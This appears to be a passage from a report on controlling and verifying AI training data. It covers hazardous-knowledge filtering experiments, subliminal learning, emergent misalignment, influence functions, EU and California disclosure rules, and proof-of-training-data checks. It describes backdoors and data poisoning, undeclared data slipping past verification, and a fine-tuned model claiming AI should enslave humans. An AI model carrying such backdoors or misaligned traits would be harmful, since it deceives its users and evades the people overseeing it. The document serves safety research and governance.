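Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. Filtering reduced the score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because guessing would score 25%, and the margin above that fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The calculation is fair, but the unfiltered model had so little hazardous knowledge that the result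 is weak evidence about models with much more. They found no significant loss of ability elsewhere, and didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

A failed filter in the same experiment is more informative. The team tested its classifiers on documents written by language models, and half of the task was to recognise harmful ones. The best classifier, a large model given written instructions, got an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.96. But when the team added it as a second stage after a smaller classifier, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained without filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents. The team could not have learned of this failure from the classifier's score and had to train a model to discover it.

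Document filters also have a more basic weakness, which is that a document can pass the filter and still contain some of what the filter is meant to exclude. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French although its developers had kept only English documents. Some of those documents quoted a sentence or two of French. A reviewer checking whether each document was in English would have passed them all.

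Rathi and Radford therefore removed individual tokens instead of documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, a closely related field. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and the largest predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

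The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering a frontier corpus. But the largest models have far more than 1.8 billion parameters, and a larger model may also learn more from the few passages a filter misses.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) studied those misses in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. When they let even a small share of the Spanish stories through, the model's Spanish improved quickly. They propose directing what the model learns from stories labelled as Spanish into a reserved part of the network, then deleting that part after training. What the model learns from unlabelled Spanish stories mostly ends up there too, so the method tolerates more labelling errors than filtering does. In a second experiment, which aimed to remove biology from a model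 trained on Wikipedia, the method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

The same experiment supports O'Brien and colleagues on tampering. A model treated with a standard unlearning method needed training on 13 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an unfiltered model, while the filtered models needed 85 to 92 million.

The amount of hazardous text that gets past the filter matters a great deal, at least in small models. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work if the developer sets it to remove far too much and has enough computing power to make up for the lost text. A data requirement for hazardous knowledge should therefore limit how much the filter misses, even if that means removing harmless pages too.

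Companies have begun to filter too. OpenAI said it filtered harmful content, especially on hazardous biology, from the pretraining data of its open-weight model (quoted in Fortune, 2025). But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers who mentioned such filters had explained precisely what they removed or how they judged the result.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, has published a comparison for a much larger model. Before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it removed data related to cyberattacks from the training material, and it also trained a comparison version without this removal. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the test. An agent gets a program's source code, its compiled form and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, in software such as the Linux kernel. It has three attempts to make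 the program run code of the agent's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the comparison version had gained 57 points over Kimi K3, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain. The released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, even though its additional training contained less hacking material.

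Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. According to Maier, the company removed security data from the general mid-training data and the reinforcement learning tasks, which both come after pretraining. Whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking from the web presumably stayed in the weights, so this isn't really a test of filtering a pretraining corpus. A model trained from scratch on a filtered corpus might have lost more.

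The model probably wouldn't have lost all its hacking ability, because hacking draws on so much ordinary programming. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that Moonshot deliberately kept the general coding skills. A model that can read a large program, find its memory errors and keep trying until something works already has most of what the test requires. The test also supplies the source code and a hint, much as O'Brien and colleagues supplied the abstracts.

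Moonshot aimed to keep its model from being more capable at cyberattacks than any model already available, a much weaker goal than making it harmless. Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released version matched a leading closed model from June 2026 on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Someone who knew only that Moonshot had removed the hacking data would have underestimated how well the model could carry out cyberattacks.

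### Traits that don't show in the documents

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the corpus but fails for propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. They cite two earlier groups who filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. Some of the resulting models were easier to prompt into bad behaviour than unfiltered models given the same safety training, possibly because a model has to recognise harmful text to avoid producing it. Rathi and Radford found no such problem when they filtered out medical text, and their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered baseline did.

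The best-known evidence against the second step of the argument also concerns propensities. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

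They repeated this with a model that earlier training had made malicious, this time also removing numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The copy trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on numbers from ordinary models.

The checks in this experiment passed both the malicious model's lists and an ordinary model's lists, so a pass did not show which kind of model had produced a list. Unlike the backdoor in the number lists for Michael, the trait appeared without any additional clean data.

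However, the effect generally required both models to be built on the same base model. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a proof that if two networks start from the same weights, a small step by the first towards imitating the second on any inputs also moves it towards the second's other behaviour, or at least not away from it. A developer should therefore be fairly safe from the effect when pretraining a new model from random weights on an old model's text, but less safe when post-training a copy of a model on that model's answers.

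*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect even more narrowly to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Pretraining changes all the weights, so the effect shouldn't occur there if this explanation is right. The explanation is hard to apply to the strongest results because Cloud and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it works. It also doesn't fit another of their experiments, in which a small image classifier learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits after all its weights were trained on another network's outputs for random noise.

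A visible defect in the data can also have a much broader effect than one would expect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

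The defect in this dataset is visible, and a reviewer with a requirement of "no insecure code" would have rejected it. It is harder to judge how serious the defect is. An engineer who found insecure code in a training set would expect the model to write insecure code, and might accept that if the model would never be used to write programs.

In one control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples showed no broad misalignment. This is another problem for data checks, because a program that scans the code for security holes would report the same number in both datasets.

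*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would go badly. A dataset's effect therefore depends on the model trained on it, and a certificate for the dataset alone would leave out information needed to predict that effect. A developer who examines both the data and the starting model may be able to foresee some of these effects.

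### From an output back to the data

If a model gives a parent the wrong dose, the developer will want to know which documents are to blame. Influence functions estimate this. They ask how much some quantity f, such as the probability of the wrong dose, would change if a document z had been missing from the N training documents:

change in f ≈ (1/N) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) describes how the model's error on the document depends on each weight, ∇f describes how the wrong dose depends on each weight, and H describes how the average error over all documents curves as the weights change. Roughly, a document has a large influence if learning it and producing the wrong dose involve the same weights.

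The motor team's straight line shows what kind of estimate this is. A false reference temperature, 190 instead of 200, lowered the corrected temperature by 3.2 degrees at a reading of 130, so removing that point raises it by 3.2 degrees. The line passes 4 degrees away from the false point, and the formula gives

4 × (1/5 + (130 − 100)(200 − 100) / 25,000) ≈ 1.3

The formula gets the direction right but gives less than half of the true size, because it assumes that removing one point barely moves the line, and with only five points it moves a lot. With billions of documents this error practically disappears, but other errors arise. For a model with 52 billion parameters, H has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which no computer can store. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues handled models of that size by approximating H with a much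 simpler structure. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which pretraining normally doesn't.

They found that influence was concentrated in a small part of the data but still spread over many documents, so an answer can rarely be traced to a single document. Rathi and Radford note that influence can also vary a lot from token to token within a document. Chen and colleagues propose using influence functions to choose which documents to filter, which would at least base the choice on a document's estimated effect rather than its subject.

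OLMoTrace, which Ai2 released in 2025, searches more than four trillion tokens of training data in a few seconds for text that matches a model's answer. It finds the longest runs of words that appear in both, keeps the most unusual ones and shows the documents they come from. If the answer says "5 ml every four hours for children under six", OLMoTrace may find a page with those words. But the model could have learned the dose from many other pages that word it differently. Ai2's researchers warn against treating a match as the cause of the answer.

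In functional safety, traceability instead means links between requirements, code and tests. IEC 61508 recommends tracing in both directions, more strongly for the higher safety integrity levels. An engineer can start from the requirement to cut the power at 130 degrees and find the line of code that does it and the test that checks it, or start from any line of code and find the requirement that justifies it. Developers record these links when they write the code, and they know what each line is for. A missing link shows that somebody forgot a requirement or added something that no requirement called for.

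Influence functions and OLMoTrace both start from a model's output, so they can help investigate a failure but can't show that the data cover a requirement nobody has tested the model against. Influence functions estimate which training examples caused the output, but not what those examples were meant to achieve. OLMoTrace finds training text that resembles the output, without showing that the text caused it. The road vehicle standards can require developers to link each safety requirement to a data requirement, but nothing yet shows that a model trained on data meeting the data requirement will behave as the safety requirement specifies.

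### Data control or model tests

Every result above about behaviour came from testing a trained model, including the discovery that Anthropic's most accurate classifier made a poor filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that researchers don't yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to a model's capabilities. Someone could therefore conclude that only tests of the trained model count as evidence of its behaviour. If a developer has to run those tests anyway, checking the data may look like an expensive way to predict their results.

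But tests of the model miss things too. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, circuit breaking and filtering looked about equally good on the initial tests. Those scores alone couldn't have told a tester that a little training on Wikipedia would undo circuit breaking but not filtering. The history of the training data explained the difference. Knowing that history matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't test every version that other people will make.

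Tests are also poor at finding behaviour that appears only under rare conditions. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, so trying them all to find a backdoor is impractical. Searching the data has a different chance of success, though the 250-document study suggests that it may also fail. A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge can mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it declines to answer or that the questions were badly chosen. A record that the developer removed the relevant text makes it more likely that the model lacks the knowledge.

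IEC 61508 requires both verification of the software and validation of the finished system, so counting only tests as evidence would depart from the standard. But verifying source code is informative because engineers have reason to trust the compiler, and checks on training data have no comparable support.

Paired training can provide some of that support. A developer trains two small models, one with the suspect material and one without, and compares what they can do, with and without supplied documents and after an attempt to restore the missing knowledge. This tests the training process itself. Results from small models don't always hold for large ones, so Moonshot's full-scale comparison is stronger evidence, even though its result was disappointing.

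The weight given to corpus evidence should therefore depend on the claim it is meant to support. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, which agrees with most of these experiments. A developer with a well-tested filter and a paired comparison can reasonably argue that its model lacks knowledge of a certain field of virology, as long as the model has no search tool. For hacking, the same kind of work supports only a claim that the model is somewhat worse at it than it would have been without filtering. Even a flawless corpus report adds very little support for a claim that the model won't deceive its users, so the developer has to rely almost entirely on testing the model.

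## Who can inspect the data and the records

Outsiders usually can't check whether a developer's filter is well tested or its manifest is complete. IEC 61508 requires a functional safety assessment, in which someone independent of the system's developers examines the evidence and judges whether the system is safe enough. For a frontier corpus, it isn't clear who could do this or how they would get access to the data.

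### The assessor in IEC 61508

The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) distinguishes assessment from auditing and validation. Auditors check whether people followed the safety procedures, without judging whether the result is safe. Validation compares the finished system with its written safety requirements. An assessor uses the results of both and judges whether the requirements were sufficient. In the motor project, that would include questioning whether 130 °C is the right threshold. The assessor then recommends accepting the system, accepting it with qualifications or rejecting it.

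Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces an IEC table in which the required independence of the assessor rises with the safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 requires only one person who didn't work on the system, SIL 2 an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 an independent organisation. Where there are two options, a new or complex design is a reason to choose the stricter one.

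Omron points out that a note in IEC 61508 allows the independent organisation to belong to the same company as the developers if the assessors have separate management and resources. Other companies hire a certifier such as Intertek, which offers independent assessment for SIL 3 and above (Intertek, 2026).

A general-purpose model has no SIL, but it is new and complex, so IEC's reasoning favours an outside organisation. Competent assessors may be harder to find than independent ones. In a draft of part 1, IEC (1997) advises assessing people's competence more rigorously for newer designs. Few people have experience with both safety assessment and corpora of trillions of tokens, and many of those who know such corpora well probably work for the developers.

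### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's 2024 AI Act comes close to creating such an assessor for some systems. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or controls a medical device. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Providers must also examine the data for biases and gaps. These criteria resemble the four data properties in the road sign example and depend just as much on a stated use.

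Where the Act requires an outside assessment, the assessing body can get full access to the datasets if it needs them. National authorities have a similar right. But most providers of systems for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, can do the assessment themselves.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, set new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. It also moved machinery to a group of products that sector-specific law covers, so Article 10 won't apply directly to an AI version of the blade guard.

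A recruitment company that builds on another company's language model can't check that model's pretraining corpus. Under the amended Act, it has to agree in writing with the supplier on the information and technical access it needs to comply. It is unclear whether complying with Article 10 would require access to the corpus, and a supplier would presumably argue that it doesn't.

### General-purpose models in the EU

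Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write two documents about their data. One is technical documentation. National authorities can request it, as can the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a form for this documentation that covers the type and origin of the data, how the provider obtained and selected them, the number of data points, and the methods for cleaning them and detecting unsuitable sources or biases. The form requires only descriptions, so a provider can complete it without supplying a data manifest or any filter's measured error rate. Companies that build on the model get a shorter version of the documentation.

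The other document is a public summary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies its contents, which are much less detailed than a configuration record:

- **Size.** For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes: under a billion tokens, a billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The 15.5 trillion tokens of Kimi K2 and the 36 trillion of Qwen3 fall into the same box. The exact mixture of sources can stay secret.
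- **Public datasets.** The provider names and links every dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type.
- **Web crawls.** If the provider crawled the web itself, it lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- **Licensed data.** The provider states whether it has commercial licences and for what type of data, but doesn't have to name the licensors.
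- **Synthetic data.** The provider names any model on the market that generated training data, and describes any other.
- **Illegal content.** The provider describes how it avoided or removed such material, without details that would reveal trade secrets.

The domain list doesn't cover ready-made collections such as Common Crawl. A developer that took ten billion pages from Common Crawl could therefore just link to it, while one that crawled the same pages itself would have to list a tenth of the domains, probably millions of them. Even that list wouldn't identify individual pages or their versions.

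The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it won't check whether particular works were in the training data. A provider could probably leave out an embarrassing source without the AI Office noticing, unless a former employee or a court case revealed it.

The 2026 amendment gives the AI Office stronger powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which should include most well-known chatbots. Officials can enter offices, examine and copy data, and order a company to keep records. The Office can also appoint independent auditors. These powers are for enforcing the rules for such systems and don't include a general right to assess a corpus, but enforcement could still lead officials to examine one. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned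 systems that foreseeably generate child abuse material and lack adequate safeguards, and the European Union gives data cleaning as an example of a safeguard.

### California and ISO/IEC 42001

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The law lists twelve items for the summary to cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned them, and when it collected and first used them. Developers can give the number of data points as a general range. The law has no penalty of its own and doesn't provide for anyone to compare the summary with the data.

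ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, is voluntary, but companies can be certified to it. Annex A has five controls for data, which cover acquisition, quality, provenance, preparation and use in development. A company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. The certifier checks that the company has suitable processes and follows them, which in IEC 61508's terms is closer to an audit than to an assessment. A certificate therefore doesn't show that anyone independent has checked the corpus for errors such as wrong drug doses.

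| Rule | Who sees the information | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Authorities, and outside assessors where the Act requires them | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 53, documentation | AI Office and national authorities on request; a shorter version for companies building on the model | Since 2 August 2025, with an exemption for many open models |
| AI Act, Article 53, public summary | Everyone | Since 2 August 2025; by 2 August 2027 for models already on the market then |
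| AB 2013 | Everyone | Since 1 January 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A | The certifier | Only if a company adopts the standard |

The 2026 amendment didn't change the dates for Article 53, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on how much they disclosed about the models they offered in May 2025. Twelve of its hundred criteria concern how a company acquired its data, including the five largest sources of each kind. Another five cover the data's size, languages and subjects, whether an outsider has direct access to the data, and whether the company describes it in enough detail for someone to reproduce it.

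| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

Without IBM, the averages would be 25% and 8%. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta got their only point for data properties by stating the size of the data. At least eleven of the thirteen companies therefore got no point for giving an outsider direct access. Some may have confidential arrangements they don't mention, but outsiders can't rely on those. No company published how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

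System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, contain at most a short passage on training data. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, lists public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by contractors, data from users who agreed to share it, and synthetic text. It mentions deduplication and classification, but not how much text they removed. OpenAI's cards for the GPT-5 series are similarly general. By contrast, Ettinger and colleagues report how many documents remained after each filter for Olmo 3, and anyone can download the corpus and look for mistakes. However, an open release doesn't require anyone to inspect the data or make anyone responsible for recommending acceptance or rejection.

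### Reasons for keeping the data secret

Developers have commercial reasons to keep their data secret, since a competitor who knew the exact filters and mixture could skip years of experiments. The European Commission accepts this and sets different levels of detail for different sources. xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that AB 2013 would force it to give up trade secrets. IBM's perfect score shows that a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do, but IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, so it had less to lose than the developer of a frontier model. Trade secrecy is mainly an argument against publication, since an assessor can sign a confidentiality agreement.

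Copyright is harder to deal with. Wan and colleagues suggest that ongoing lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their data, and mention that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. The public has an interest in knowing about infringement, so a developer's fear of being caught is a poor reason for secrecy, but it still affects what developers will do voluntarily. A detailed manifest written for a safety assessor could later become evidence in court, so a developer's lawyers may advise against creating it. Limiting the assessor's task to safety would help only partly, because the same list of sources could also be used to show infringement.

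Privacy is a good argument against publishing some data. Releasing users' conversations or a page about someone's illness would let far more people read them. But an assessor doesn't need a copy of the data. They could run search programs on the developer's computers and receive only counts, then read a small sample on site.

### Checking without publication

The developer's own staff would be the cheapest assessors, and with separate management they might satisfy IEC's definition of independence. They would still work for a company that loses money if they delay a release. A certifier also depends on the developer if the developer chooses and pays it. A government body looks like a better choice if it can hire enough specialists and has a legal right to see the data. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has studied data poisoning and frontier models. Such a body might still be a poor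 choice for a developer in a rival country.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust that would supply training data, suggests using third-party verifiers who are legally bound to secrecy. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a method that would reveal less to the verifier. The developer and the verifier would agree on a secure cluster that has no permanent storage and can't communicate with the outside world. The cluster would run the checks on the original data and weights, and the verifier would hold only their hashes.

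A developer could also publish the root of its hash tree when it releases a model. If an investigator asked for the corpus two years later, anyone could check that the developer had handed over the same files. The root is only 32 bytes and reveals practically nothing about the text. Publishing the hashes of all the documents would let authors look for exact copies of their work, which some developers would want to avoid. Neither the Commission's template nor AB 2013 requires even the root, although publishing it would take almost no effort.

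The root doesn't prove that the model was trained on those files. An auditor of the motor program can rebuild it and compare the result, but rebuilding a frontier model would cost as much as training it, and small hardware differences would still change the weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a cheaper substitute, which they call proof-of-training-data. The developer gives a verifier the data, the training code and the checkpoints saved along the way, and the verifier runs several tests:

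1. The verifier recomputes the random seed from the hashes of all the documents. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one letter in one document would produce a completely different order. This makes it very hard to invent a false corpus afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.
2. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint predicts the text the model has just read better than text it has never seen. Models show this effect most strongly right after reading a document, so a checkpoint that lacks it probably didn't come from the declared data.
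3. The verifier looks for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints, then retrains the suspicious segments and compares the results.

The new tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute if the verifier samples 1% of the data. For the main pretraining phase of Olmo 3, that would cost roughly $26,000, not including the cost of retraining segments.

Choi and colleagues simulated several ways of cheating. In one, they added undeclared text to a single segment, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more in the form of computer code. The prediction test missed both additions because a verifier can't test undeclared documents. But the weights changed suspiciously in that segment, and retraining the segment revealed the addition.

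Smaller additions are harder to detect. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier retrains ten at random, using 1% of the training compute. If the developer added detectable amounts of text to a tenth of the segments, the verifier has a 65% chance of picking at least one of them. If the developer added text to only one segment, the chance is 1%, unless the addition can be detected from the weights. Choi and colleagues state that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, so it couldn't rule out 250 undeclared documents.

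The evidence also comes from small models. The researchers trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens, about 1/4,000 as many as Qwen3 was trained on, and tested the prediction effect on public models with up to a billion parameters. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but weakened near the end of training.

The protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the data for that stage don't exist yet when the developer has to compute the seed. For a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, a verifier could at best use the protocol to confirm the pretraining data, and would need other evidence about the reinforcement learning tasks from which Moonshot says it removed hacking material.
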